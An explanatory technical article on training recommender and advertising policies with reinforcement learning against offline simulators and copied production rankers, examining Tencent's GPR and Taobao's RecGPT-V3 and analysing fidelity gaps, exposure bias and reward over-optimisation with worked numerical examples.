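# Offline simulators as reward sources for recommender reinforcement learning: fidelity and over-optimisation

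## How a ranking model becomes a training reward

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, products or advertisements, to show a user from a catalogue too large to browse. Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by giving each output a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Several large platforms now combine the two by using a copy of their own ranking model to compute the reward offline, with no user involved. The leading example is GPR, an advertising model that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built at the Chinese internet company Tencent.

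### From the catalogue to the screen

Industrial recommenders work in stages because accurate models take too much compute to score every item. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as pulling thousands of candidates from a catalogue of billions, and ranking as rescoring them with heavier models and richer data. Retrieval has to be fast and can be imprecise, as long as it doesn't miss the good items. The ranking model, or ranker, has to distinguish good candidates from slightly better ones. It usually outputs two probabilities: pCTR, the predicted chance that the user clicks an item once it appears, and pCVR, the predicted chance that a click leads to a conversion such as a purchase.

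Reranking then evaluates the list as a whole. Ten nearly identical pairs of running shoes may each score well but still make a poor page, so this stage trades a little predicted interest for variety. The finished list for one request is called the slate.

Advertising adds an auction. Advertisers pay for different events, so the platform first has to put their bids on one scale. Kocher and Arun (2026), in *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings in E-Commerce*, state the general rule: an impression (one showing of an ad) is worth the probability of the paid-for event times the revenue when it happens. For an advertiser who bids per conversion, *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (2024) accordingly multiplies the click probability, the conversion probability and the bid. Platforms usually quote the result per thousand impressions, as eCPM:

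eCPM = 1000 × pCTR × pCVR × bid

Suppose two shoe shops each bid $50 per sale. The ranker gives the first shop's ad a pCTR of 3% and a pCVR of 2%, so its eCPM is 1000 × 0.03 × 0.02 × 50 = $30. The second shop's ad has a pCTR of 1% and a pCVR of 8%, so its eCPM is $40 and it wins the slot, despite having a third of the predicted clicks. But if the second ad's true conversion rate is 5%, a thousand impressions of it are worth $25, and the platform has shown the wrong ad. Nobody will notice the mistake from this one request, because the first ad was never shown.

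The log's basic limitation is that it holds no outcomes for the thousands of candidates that never reached the slate. It records only the request, the items on the slate and what the user did with each of them. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) points out that the previous recommender's policy controls which items users see, and so which items the data cover. Exposure bias is the distortion that results when a ranker learns only from items an earlier system selected. This bias also tends to reinforce itself. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes later models recommending much the same items as their predecessors, with popular items over-represented. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes the same problem in advertising, where the training data contain only ads that won an auction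 and appeared, but the live model has to choose from a much larger pool, including types of ad that the training data barely represent.

### Why the log is not enough

A policy can be trained on the log alone, by imitation. Many newer recommenders are generative, meaning that one model generates an item's code piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which every item has a short fixed-length code and the software blocks any invalid continuation. Imitation training raises the probability of the codes of items that users chose.

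Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that copies the log will mostly repeat old decisions, because the log contains only what the old policy produced. If the new policy proposes a tent to someone whose log is all shoes, the log has neither a click on the tent nor a refusal. Counting the missing click as a refusal would train the policy never to propose anything new.

One compromise is to reward the policy for recovering items the user later chose, since the log does record those. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) abandons a reward of this sort, partly because it was too sparse. All the outputs sampled for a user could receive the same score, which left nothing to learn from. The tent would also still score zero, because it is not among the items the user later chose.

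*KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objection to training on real users, which is that a half-trained policy annoys them and collects bad data, which then damages its own training. Training this way would also be far too slow, because each impression yields only a click or no click. Telling a click rate of 2.0% from one of 2.2% takes about 80,000 impressions of each item, by a standard sample-size calculation (5% significance, 80% power). GPR typically generates 40 candidates for every request in training, and an ad slot can show only one of them. Zhang and colleagues ruled out scoring all the candidates on the live ranker without showing them to users, because the computation would be prohibitive and would slow down the service.

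### Reward oracles

The remaining option is to predict the outcome offline. A reward oracle is whatever supplies the reward for a candidate during training, whether or not that reward is accurate.

The most direct choice is a ranker copied from production. GPR does this, with a reward based mainly on predicted eCPM. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* uses a similar approach for a model that writes descriptive tags instead of items. It retrieves items that match the tags, scores them with the production ranker and averages the top scores. Because the ranker already determines what users see, a policy that scores well on it will get its candidates through the pipeline. But the policy can earn reward just by matching the ranker's output, even where exposure bias has made that output wrong.

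A company can also train a reward model on its logs solely to supply training rewards. *ReAlign* (2026) does this for reranking. One part of its reward model learns from users' browsing paths which positions they see, and another learns from engagement how valuable the items in those positions are. Together, the two parts score a whole list. The reward model runs only during training, so it adds no computation when the system serves recommendations.

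A user simulator goes further by modelling a whole visit. *KuaiSim* first samples clicks, likes and other immediate responses. It keeps a patience counter that falls faster when recommendations are poor, and ends the session when the counter gets too low. Then it samples the number of days until the user returns. The reward can therefore reflect outcomes that no single click prediction covers, such as a long session or a return visit. The simulation also adds assumptions, because the experimenter picks the starting patience, the rate at which it falls and the threshold for leaving.

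More recent simulators use large language models. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), an engagement simulator with 8 billion parameters takes the user's history into account and supplies the rewards for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Predicted reward and users' ratings correlate at 0.70, which is respectable but leaves about half of the variance unexplained. A correlation across all the rated items is also weak evidence about the few items with the highest predicted reward, which are the ones a policy will learn to propose.

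Copied rankers, log-trained reward models and simulators like these all rely on recorded behaviour for information about users. None contains an observation of this user with this tent, so the tent's reward is an extrapolation. Xu and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right, which isn't possible for a recommendation.

### Training on the scores

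The common training method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in language models. For each request, the current policy samples a group of candidates and the oracle scores them. Each candidate's group-relative advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. An update then makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the cycle repeats with fresh samples. For example, if four ads have simulated eCPMs of $20, $30, $30 and $40, the average is $30, the standard deviation is about $7.1, and the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4.

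In the compact form that *ReMaRL* (2026) gives, training maximises the average over the samples of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the probability of the sampled choice under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping removes the gain from pushing ρ outside a narrow band around 1, which limits how far one batch can shift the policy. This protection is incomplete because, as Zheng and colleagues show, the update for a candidate with a negative advantage keeps growing as ρ grows, so a few bad candidates can dominate training.

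The last term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀. It is the average, over choices drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each choice is under π than under π₀. The coefficient β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, without the penalty, a policy trained on an imperfect reward may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. But the penalty depends only on distance, so it holds back good changes along with bad ones. Its strength also varies with the set-up. *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, which lets drift build up over several rounds, and the loss that Zhang and colleagues give for GPR has clipping but no KL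 term.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards. If the four eCPMs above were $30.00, $30.10, $30.10 and $30.20, the advantages would be exactly the same. A ten-cent difference, which may be only noise in the ranker, would then push the policy as hard as the ten-dollar difference did.

### Ordering and calibration

Engineers mostly judge a ranker by its AUC and its calibration. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the ranker orders examples. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn positive example, such as a click, scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Perfect ordering gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Calibration measures whether predictions are too high or too low overall. It is the predicted total divided by the observed total, and its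 ideal value is 1. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) reports both kinds of measure for conversion predictions because advertising depends on both.

A model can rank items well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. For example, if two of ten impressions led to clicks, a model that predicts 0.9 for the two clicked items and 0.6 for the other eight has a perfect AUC of 1, but it predicts 6.6 clicks in total instead of 2, a calibration ratio of 3.3. A model that predicts 0.2 for every item gets the total exactly right, but its AUC is 0.5, with ties counted as half, so it is useless for choosing between items. *Field-aware Calibration* (2019) points out that cutting every prediction by 10% leaves AUC unchanged, and *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that the same holds for any strictly increasing rescaling.

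A revenue reward depends on the size of the predicted conversion rates as well as their order, because each prediction is multiplied by a bid. GRPO removes only the scale that all the rewards in a group share, so it doesn't correct errors that differ between ads. Suppose one ad has a true conversion rate of 1% and a bid of $100, and another has a rate of 4% and a bid of $20. A click is worth $1.00 on the first and $0.80 on the second. If the ranker predicts 1% and 8%, it has the two conversion rates in the right order and its AUC doesn't suffer. But the second ad now scores $1.60 per click, and with equal click rates training will push the policy towards the worse ad.

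Engineers often compute AUC pooled over all requests. A ranker can then score well by separating people who click a lot from people who hardly ever click, which doesn't help it choose among forty candidates for one person. A company can also compute AUC and the calibration ratio only on items that someone was shown, because only those have outcomes. A ranker can therefore do well on both measures in the log and still give a badly wrong score to an item that wasn't shown, such as the tent.

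### Two gaps

Three quantities help in judging a policy trained this way. G is the goal, what the company ultimately wants, such as users who stay and advertisers who profit. M is the live metric, such as clicks or revenue per thousand impressions, measured when the policy serves real users. S is the simulated reward, the oracle's estimate of M. The fidelity gap is S − M. The proxy gap is M − G, but G rarely has the same units as M, or any units at all, so in practice one asks whether a change that improves M also improves G.

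A fidelity gap can arise even when the ranker is unbiased on every item. Fan and colleagues give an example in which two ads each have a true click rate of 0.5. The model predicts either 0.6 or 0.4 for each, independently and with equal chances, so it is right on average. The system picks the ad with the higher prediction. That prediction is 0.6 three times in four, so the chosen ad has an average predicted rate of 0.55 but a live rate of 0.5. With ten such ads, the winner's predicted rate is almost always 0.6, while its live rate is still 0.5. On a large real advertising dataset, they found calibration errors above 3% on the selected ads when they applied no correction.

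Training changes the gap between the simulator's estimate and the true outcome, because it moves the policy towards whatever the oracle scores highly. A constant gap would do little harm, since a simulator that overstated every policy by 10% would still rank the best one first. Liu and colleagues note that a reward model can be accurate on average over its data and still mislead, because optimisation can concentrate on the regions where its errors are large. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises S while the true outcome stalls or falls.

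The two gaps are independent, as two invented cases show. In the first, advertisers pay per click and the simulator predicts clicks perfectly. The policy learns to show more ads with "free" in the headline because they attract clicks. Per 10,000 impressions, both simulated and live clicks rise from 200 to 300, so the fidelity gap is zero. But sales fall from 10 to 6, because most of the new visitors leave when they see a price. The advertisers are paying 50% more for fewer sales, and some of them will advertise elsewhere.

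In the second case, an online bookshop counts purchases net of returns, which is all its owner cares about, so there is almost no proxy gap. In the log, however, poetry appeared only to people who already read it, and they bought a lot of it. The ranker therefore predicts that poetry will sell well to anyone, and the policy starts recommending it to everybody. Simulated purchases per thousand impressions rise from 20 to 35, while live purchases fall to 12.

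An A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new system, would reveal the bookshop's mistake once enough orders came in. The same test on the click-paid ads, with clicks as the metric, would show a 50% improvement.

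## Tencent's GPR: training against an offline copy of the ad system

GPR (Generative Pre-trained Recommender) selects ads for Weixin Channels, the video service inside Tencent's messaging app. The service has hundreds of millions of active users and tens of millions of ads, and the set of available ads keeps changing. GPR generates a short series of codes for each ad, ordered from coarse to fine. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a path from "Mobile Phones" to "Brand A" to "Item X", but the real codes come from a clustering algorithm and needn't match categories a person would name.

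Zhang and colleagues present GPR as a single model that replaces the usual retrieval and ranking stages, but its role in production is narrower. *OneRanker* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the live pipeline on the same platform, where GPR retrieves candidate ads and separate pre-ranking and fine-ranking stages then decide which of them a user sees.

### Training before the simulator

In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a year of behaviour by hundreds of millions of anonymised users. By default, it has four parallel outputs, each of which predicts a complete series of codes. A user who is shopping for a phone and planning a holiday can then get candidates for both, instead of candidates that blend the two interests.

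Tencent then repeats the imitation with more weight on commercially valuable examples. The weight is proportional to eCPM for an ad that a user only saw, to eCPM divided by pCTR for a clicked ad, and to eCPM divided by pCTR × pCVR for a conversion. The first shoe shop from the earlier auction had a pCTR of 3%, a pCVR of 2% and a bid of $50, so its three values, calculated per single impression, are $0.03, $1 and $50. Each is the revenue Tencent could expect once the recorded event had happened. For the conversion, the two predictions cancel and leave only the bid. The ranker's predictions therefore affect GPR even at this stage, but only for ads that users saw.

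Reinforcement learning removes that limit by scoring ads that never appeared. Zhang and colleagues' version, HEPO (Hierarchy Enhanced Policy Optimization), gets its main reward from the simulator.

### Inside the simulator

The simulator runs on snapshots of the production system. Zhang and colleagues say the snapshots lag slightly but don't say by how much. Each snapshot contains the retrieval indices, which hold the available ads in searchable form, the business rules, and the software that turns raw data into model inputs. The simulator needs the rules because an ad that has spent its budget can't earn anything, however attractive it looks. It also needs the same input software, since even an exact copy of the ranker would give different predictions if, for example, the offline system counted a user's recent clicks over a different period.

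The rule for choosing between ads that share the same codes can also affect the reward. In an offline test of GPR's coding scheme, 20.6% of items shared their codes with another item. *UniVA* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Tencent model that gets its rewards from a simulator of the same design. When several ads share the same codes, it picks the eligible ad with the highest bid, both in the simulator and live. Without a shared rule, the simulator could score one ad while the live system showed another.

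Tencent copies the pCTR and pCVR models from production, and periodically loads a newer version of GPR from the training pipeline. If GPR learns to exploit an error caused by exposure bias in those models, the live ranking stages are unlikely to catch it, because they use much the same predictions.

For each request, GPR generates candidates by beam search. At each level the search extends the most promising partial series of codes and drops the rest, until it has K complete ads, typically 40. The copied rankers score every ad, and the simulator combines their predictions into a reward, which Zhang and colleagues call final_value:

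R = eCPM + (1/N) × (α₁ × target₁ + … + α_N × target_N)

The N targets are auxiliary predictions such as pCTR and pCVR. Their weights, the α's, set how much predicted revenue GPR may give up for more predicted clicks or conversions. Zhang and colleagues don't publish the weights.

The simulator also records the probability that GPR gave to each code it generated, which training uses to compute the ratio ρ. If the version in the simulator gave a code a probability of 0.10 and the current version gives it 0.15, ρ is 1.5. Using ρ to correct for changes in the policy, called off-policy correction, is only approximate here because it assumes that the old policy sampled candidates according to its own probabilities, whereas beam search favours the most likely ones.

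The simulator copies the ad-serving software but not the market around it. HEPO treats each request or session as a separate episode, and the published description includes no mechanism for one simulated request to reduce the budget available to another. Suppose an ad has $400 of its daily budget left and an eCPM of $40, enough for 10,000 impressions. A policy that proposes it on 50,000 requests could collect the full simulated reward every time, but in the live system the ad would drop out after the first 10,000. Advertisers may also change their bids once their results change, which a snapshot can't capture.

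### Four ads and one wrong prediction

An invented example shows which prediction errors affect the policy. The auxiliary weights are zero, so the reward is just eCPM, and GPR generates four ads for one request. Ad C has a pCTR of 2%, a true conversion rate of 2% and a bid of $40, so its true eCPM is $16. The ranker predicts a conversion rate of 3%, which raises the simulated eCPM to $24. Its predictions for the other three ads are correct.

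| Ad | True eCPM | Advantage from true eCPM | Simulated eCPM | Advantage from simulated eCPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | +1.07 | $20 | +0.39 |
| B | $18 | +0.53 | $18 | 0 |
| C | $16 | 0 | $24 | +1.18 |
| D | $10 | −1.60 | $10 | −1.57 |

If the predictions were correct, training would push the policy most strongly towards A and leave C alone. With the error, it pushes the policy most strongly towards C, while A loses most of its advantage and B loses all of it. If C then replaces A on the screen, simulated revenue per thousand impressions rises from $20 to $24, but live revenue falls from $20 to $16.

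Now suppose the ranker overestimates conversions by half for all four ads, perhaps because it thinks this user buys more than she does. The simulated eCPMs become $30, $27, $24 and $15, and the advantages are exactly those from the true values. Adding $5 to every ad wouldn't change them either. In general, if each reward R becomes aR + b, with a positive, the group's mean μ becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation σ becomes aσ, so

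(aR + b − aμ − b) / aσ = (R − μ) / σ

The simulator can therefore be badly wrong about a user's overall spending, and the policy can still learn the right order. But an error specific to one ad doesn't cancel, and a group of 40 is more likely than a group of four to include a large overestimate. With auxiliary weights above zero, an error in pCVR alone also no longer cancels exactly, because it rescales eCPM but not the separate pCTR term.

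Training also depends on which ads are in the group. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), another Tencent paper, points out that beam search tends to fill a group with near-duplicates because it expands several branches of the same likely prefix. A single outlier can then determine the scale of the advantages. Eligible ads with eCPMs of $20.00, $20.20, $20.40 and $10.00 get advantages of 0.53, 0.58, 0.62 and −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid the last ad but learns almost nothing about choosing between the others. The search may also drop a valuable ad at an early level because its opening code looks unlikely, so the simulator never scores it.

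### Rewards for the coarse choices

HEPO normalises rewards within the group only at the last level, where the code determines which ad GPR proposes. The earlier codes need separate treatment. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a smartphone but rejects one from Brand A. If the rejection counted equally against every code, the policy would become less likely to propose mobile phones, even though only the brand was wrong.

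So HEPO adds a small reward, called a process reward, for coarse codes that match the user's history. It gives each code a score between 0 and 1 according to how often the code appeared in recommendations that the user responded to. It then subtracts the average score of all the codes allowed at that level, and rewards the policy in proportion to any positive difference. If the options are phones, shoes and tents, with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, so choosing phones earns 0.3 times a small scaling factor. Choosing shoes or tents earns nothing, but is not penalised.

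This reward comes from recorded behaviour, so errors in the copied ranker don't affect it. But it has its own exposure bias. A user whose log contains only shoes would generate process rewards for shoes but none for a tent.

The rest of the signal at the coarse levels comes from a value function, a model that uses the codes chosen so far to estimate the eventual reward. If its estimate is $15 before GPR chooses a category and $18 after it chooses phones, the choice gets a credit of $3 plus its process reward, ignoring discounting. HEPO combines these credits across the levels using generalised advantage estimation, a standard method that gives later credits less weight.

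The value function learns from raw rewards, so an error common to all ads no longer cancels completely. A constant $5 overestimate still cancels when HEPO subtracts one estimate from the next. But if the ranker makes every eCPM 50% too high, the two estimates become $22.50 and $27, and the credit for choosing phones rises from 3 to 4.5. The direction is still right, but this request now influences training more than it should.

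An error shared by all the ads in one category does more harm. Suppose the ranker overestimates conversions by 50% for every travel ad. If GPR has chosen travel and all the candidates are travel ads, the error cancels when they are compared. But the value function will have learned too high a value for travel, so the policy will choose that category too often.

### Requests that haven't happened yet

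Old requests become less like the ones GPR will receive as users' interests change and new ads arrive daily. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Anticipatory Request Rehearsal (ARR), which creates synthetic requests from each user's current state. For a highly active user, ARR creates one every two hours at peak times and every four hours otherwise. It creates fewer for less active users, in proportion to how often they make real requests.

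Each synthetic request includes the videos and articles the user viewed most recently. For active users, ARR reuses the profile from the previous request, because profiles change slowly. ARR queries the live system for the context, including the ad's predicted position and the user's privacy settings. The simulator then processes the request like any other.

ARR makes the training requests more like future ones, but it can't make the scores more accurate. For a logged request, engineers could compare the ranker's prediction with the recorded outcome for the ad that appeared. They can't do this for a synthetic request, which has no outcome for any ad because no user made it.

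### Simulated scores and live sales

Zhang and colleagues compared several training methods offline. Their alternative to HEPO was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of candidates, one of them marked as better. They used the ranker's predicted rewards to decide which ad was better, so the comparison is between two ways of learning from the ranker's predictions.

The table below gives the simulated rewards and two measures of ordering. nDCG scores a ranked list, giving the most weight to the top positions, and the ordered pair ratio is the share of pairs in the right order. Both use the eCPM ranking as the correct order.

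| Training method | nDCG | Ordered pair ratio | Average final_value | Maximum final_value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.3868 | 0.5292 | 0.2412 | 0.6201 |
| Value-aware fine-tuning added | 0.3925 | 0.5348 | not reported | not reported |
| Pretraining, then DPO | 0.4383 | 0.5463 | 0.2442 | 0.6659 |
| Pretraining, then HEPO | 0.4413 | 0.5509 | 0.2630 | 0.7619 |

For each request, the average is the mean score of the candidates and the maximum is the best candidate's score. Both columns then average these values over requests. HEPO improved the maximum much more than the average. That is useful if the top-scoring ads really are better, but overestimated scores also inflate the maximum more than the average, as in Fan and colleagues' example of two equal ads.

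Tencent then put five versions live in turn, comparing the first with its mature multi-stage system and each later version with the one before. The main measure was GMV, the total value of goods sold. GMV-Normal covers ads optimised for clicks or conversions, which account for most of the total. The last column is calculated from the GMV and costs figures.

| Launch | GMV | GMV-Normal | Costs | Implied GMV per unit of cost |
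|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1: initial GPR, trained with DPO | +2.11% | +2.42% | +3.29% | −1.1% |
| v0.2: HEPO replaces DPO | +0.70% | +0.67% | +0.36% | +0.3% |
| v0.3: parallel predictions and extra reasoning steps | +0.63% | +0.94% | +0.21% | +0.4% |
| v0.4: new decoder (PTD) | +0.71% | +1.04% | +0.12% | +0.6% |
| v0.5: HEPO with ARR | +0.58% | +0.81% | +0.23% | +0.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report a GMV gain of 0.71% for the new progressive token-wise decoder (PTD) in their table, but 0.58% in the text. The next launch also gained 0.58%, so the figure in the text may be a copying error.

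The percentage gain in the offline results can't be compared with the gain from the second launch. Live GMV rose 0.70% in that launch, while the average simulated reward rose from 0.2442 with DPO to 0.2630 with HEPO, an apparent gain of 7.7%. For confidentiality, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The 7.7% is meaningless because a percentage change depends on where zero is, and the rescaling moved zero to the worst candidate's score.

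The same published scores could come from raw rewards with very different percentage gains. If the raw rewards ran from 0 to 500, DPO's average would be 122.1 and HEPO's 131.5, which is indeed a gain of 7.7%. If they ran from −50 to 450, the averages would be 72.1 and 81.5, a gain of 13%. If they ran from −120 to 380, the averages would be 2.1 and 11.5, and HEPO's would be more than five times DPO's. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the raw rewards can be negative. Assuming that one common rescaling covered both models, HEPO's lead over DPO was 1.9% of the distance between the worst and best candidates, but neither this figure nor the 7.7% can be converted into revenue.

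The offline and live comparisons also involved different models. Offline, both methods started from a model pretrained with parallel predictions, which didn't go live until the third launch. The metrics differed too, since final_value includes the auxiliary targets and covers candidates that no user would see, whereas GMV counts purchases. Zhang and colleagues warn that gains in simulated final_value don't translate directly into online revenue.

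HEPO beat DPO both in simulation and live, as it would if the simulator were faithful. But with only one pair of methods, a random guess would pick the live winner half the time. The breakdown of the first launch is a little more encouraging. GMV rose 2.97% for ads no more than three days old and 1.65% for older ones. The ranker has the least data on new ads, so a policy trained on predicted rewards would probably do worst on them if it were going to fail. However, the old system may have handled new ads badly, and this version used DPO rather than HEPO.

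Tencent could test fidelity more directly by comparing each deployed version's predicted clicks, conversions and eCPM with what users did. It should already have the data, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also don't report whether the rankers stay calibrated on the ads that HEPO newly promotes, whether the simulator and the live system produce the same candidates for the same request, or how much accuracy the snapshots lose as they age. They give no live results from different points in training, so it's unclear whether more training against the same simulator would have kept helping.

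The size of the live gains is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues call the improvements statistically significant but give no confidence intervals. In Sun and colleagues' own tests on the platform, the 95% intervals for GMV extended about 1.2 percentage points either side of the estimate with 5% of traffic, and about 0.5 points with 20% or 80%. If GPR's tests were about as precise as the larger ones, its later gains of 0.58% to 0.71% would only just be distinguishable from zero.

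*UniVA* gives some indication of how much the rest of a system contributes. In a five-day test on 20% of traffic in March 2026, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared four versions with a production baseline. A version trained with GRPO raised GMV by 0.22%, and a larger decoder increased the gain to 0.36%. Adding bids and other commercial information to the ads' codes, with the same training method, increased it to 1.03%. A different reinforcement learning method, together with value estimates that guide the live search, increased it to 1.50%. The change to the codes produced the largest single increase, so a good live result for a whole system isn't much evidence that its simulated rewards are accurate.

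To guard against drift, the same team also alternates batches of reinforcement learning with batches of ordinary imitation, which keep pulling the policy back towards ads that users chose. HEPO's published loss does not include this precaution.

### When costs rise faster than sales

The first GPR launch raised costs by 3.29% and GMV by 2.11%, so GMV per unit of cost fell by about 1.1% (1.0211 / 1.0329 ≈ 0.989). Zhang and colleagues don't define "costs". Sun and colleagues report a metric of the same name on the same platform and describe a rise in it as additional spend, which suggests that "costs" means what advertisers pay.

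If it does, and GMV counts the sales their ads produced, the effect on an advertiser depends on its profit margin. An advertiser who spends $100,000 and sells $500,000 of goods would, at the average percentage changes, spend $3,290 more and sell $10,550 more. If the advertiser keeps 40% of each sale before advertising costs, the extra sales bring in $4,220, leaving it $930 better off. At 25%, they bring in about $2,640, leaving it about $650 worse off. The break-even margin is 31%, though that figure depends on the invented starting ratio of five dollars of sales per dollar spent.

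The first launch also raised the share of impressions that ended in a conversion by 3.16%, close to the rise in costs. If most advertisers pay per conversion, they may have paid about the same for each one as before, and the average conversion may have brought in slightly less money. An advertiser who bids $50 for a sale presumably values a typical sale at $50 or more, and so should welcome more sales at that price. But if the extra sales are smaller than usual, a bid based on the old average is too high until the advertiser lowers it.

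Each of the four later launches raised GMV by more than it raised costs. If the launches' effects multiply, GMV ended up an estimated 4.8% above the original system and costs about 4.2% above it. GMV per unit of cost would therefore have recovered from its initial decline and finished roughly half a percent higher than it started.

By contrast, *OneRanker* reports that costs rose more than total GMV at all three stages of its rollout, by 0.72% against 0.41%, then 1.15% against 0.78%, and finally 0.45% against 0.08%. Sun and colleagues argue that the extra spending reflects better engagement, because click and conversion rates also improved. Those improvements don't show that advertisers got enough value for the extra spending, though the GMV intervals are too wide to establish that they got less per dollar.

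HEPO's reward can't resolve this question either, because eCPM measures what advertisers are expected to pay. When the auxiliary weights are zero, an extra dollar of spending raises the reward by the same amount whether the advertiser's margin is 40% or 25%.

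## RecGPT-V3 and MARS: replaying outputs through the serving pipeline

GPR proposes an ad, which the copied rankers score directly. Two systems at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, instead train policies whose outputs users don't see. RecGPT-V3 writes short product descriptions that the retrieval stage searches with, and MARS chooses the recommendation pipeline's settings. To score these outputs, engineers first have to run the pipeline with them and see which items it returns.

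### When every sample scores zero

RecGPT-V3 helps fill "Guess What You Like", the feed on Taobao's homepage. A planning model divides a user's interests into areas such as badminton or car accessories. For each area, a language model writes several item tags, such as "waterproof large-capacity backpack", and adds codes that stand for clusters of similar products. A retrieval model then finds matching items.

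The previous version took its main reward from the log. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using a separate model to map the tags to product categories, then setting the reward to the share of the categories the user later clicked on that the tags covered. If the user later clicked on shoes, tents, lamps and kettles, and the tags covered only shoes and tents, the reward was 0.5.

Rewards like this are often sparse, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every output scores zero. If each of G independently sampled outputs has probability p of recovering something the user chose, they all miss with probability (1 − p)^G. With p = 2% and G = 16, that happens on 72% of requests. Categories are easier to hit than individual items, and V2's reward could take fractional values, so V2's groups would have had identical scores less often.

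The problem is worse when the policy has to name the exact item. In *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation*, Ding, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that 80–90% of samples produced no correct hit early in training. To address this, they pair each wrong item with the one the user chose and train the policy to prefer the user's choice. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead penalise wrong items, most heavily those to which the policy assigned the highest probability.

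Both methods produce a training signal from a group of misses, but neither adds information about the items that missed. In Tan and colleagues' version, the penalties differ only because the policy's own probabilities differ.

V2's reward also didn't match the serving path, which never used the category mapping to choose items. A tag could earn full credit for matching the tent category and still retrieve only expedition tents that the ranker would put at the bottom of the list.

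### Rewarding the top 100

RecGPT-V3 replaces the hit rate with Reinforcement Learning from Ranking Feedback (RLRF). The reward is now the average of the K highest click scores that the production ranker gives to the items retrieved by the tags:

r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

RecGPT-V3 uses K = 100. Two sets of tags rarely retrieve items with the same average score, so ties mostly disappear. The reward also comes from the ranker, which decides which candidates go further, so tags that retrieve unsuitable tents no longer get credit just for matching the category. As published, though, the calculation stops at the ranker's scores and leaves out reranking and competition with candidates from other sources. It therefore covers less of the serving path than GPR's replica of the ad system.

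Averaging only the top scores could favour narrow tags. In an invented example, K is 3 and the user's log is full of running shoes, but the user has just started planning a camping trip.

| Tags | Predicted click rates of the retrieved items | Average of top three | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| "carbon racing shoe", "marathon shoe" | 9%, 8%, 8%, 2%, 2%, 1% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| "racing shoe", "two-person tent", "camping stove" | 9%, 6%, 6%, 6%, 6%, 6% | 7.0% | 6.5% |

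The narrow set wins because its three poor items don't count. If the predictions are right and the feed has room for only three items, the narrow set is the right choice for clicks. But suppose the ranker has underestimated the camping items because its training data has no record of this user being offered one, and her true click rate on them is 9%. The broad set would then average 9% and should have won, but training pushes the policy back towards shoes.

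This failure is possible, but *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* doesn't report it. With K at 100, a narrow set would also need a hundred items that the ranker scores highly, although Taobao probably has enough running shoes to fill one. The RecGPT team found a related problem in its retrieval model, where training on clicks alone favoured popular items over items that matched the tags. The team added a relevance objective to that model, with half the weight of the click objective. The RLRF reward has no such term for the retrieved items.

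### Three thresholds

RLRF checks the tags themselves. An output keeps its click reward only if it passes thresholds for alignment, diversity and length; otherwise its reward is zero. V2 introduced all three scores. The length score is highest for tags of six to eleven words. The diversity score is the average distance between the tags' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning.

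The alignment score comes from a reward model that rates how well each tag meets human quality standards and suits the interest area. In V2, annotators labelled some outputs, a language model learned to grade outputs from those and other examples, and the reward model learned from its grades. The grader agreed with human annotators about 82% of the time on whether a set of tags was of the highest quality. Because the alignment score doesn't depend on predicted clicks, it can be low for an absurd tag even if that tag retrieves popular products. But it doesn't measure whether a sensible tag leads to items that the user will want.

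The team chose thresholds after trying a sum of the scores in V2. Diversity was easier to improve than accuracy, so late in training the policy gained diversity while its accuracy fell. The team's top-30 hit rate, the share of predictions that matched a category the user interacted with, was 27.38% with the summed reward, 29.20% with imitation training alone and 32.60% with thresholds. Training on the sum is a reported case of over-optimisation, though the policy exploited the easy part of a combined reward rather than an error in a ranker.

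In a small group, when one output fails a threshold, training can favour a weak one. Suppose four outputs have average click scores of 8%, 7%, 6% and 5%, and the first fails the alignment check. Its reward drops to zero, and the group's average falls from 6.5% to 4.5%. The output with the lowest click score, 5%, is now above average, so training makes it more likely. An output also gains nothing by passing a threshold by a wide margin. The two shoe tags above would lose no reward if their wording differed just enough to pass the diversity check.

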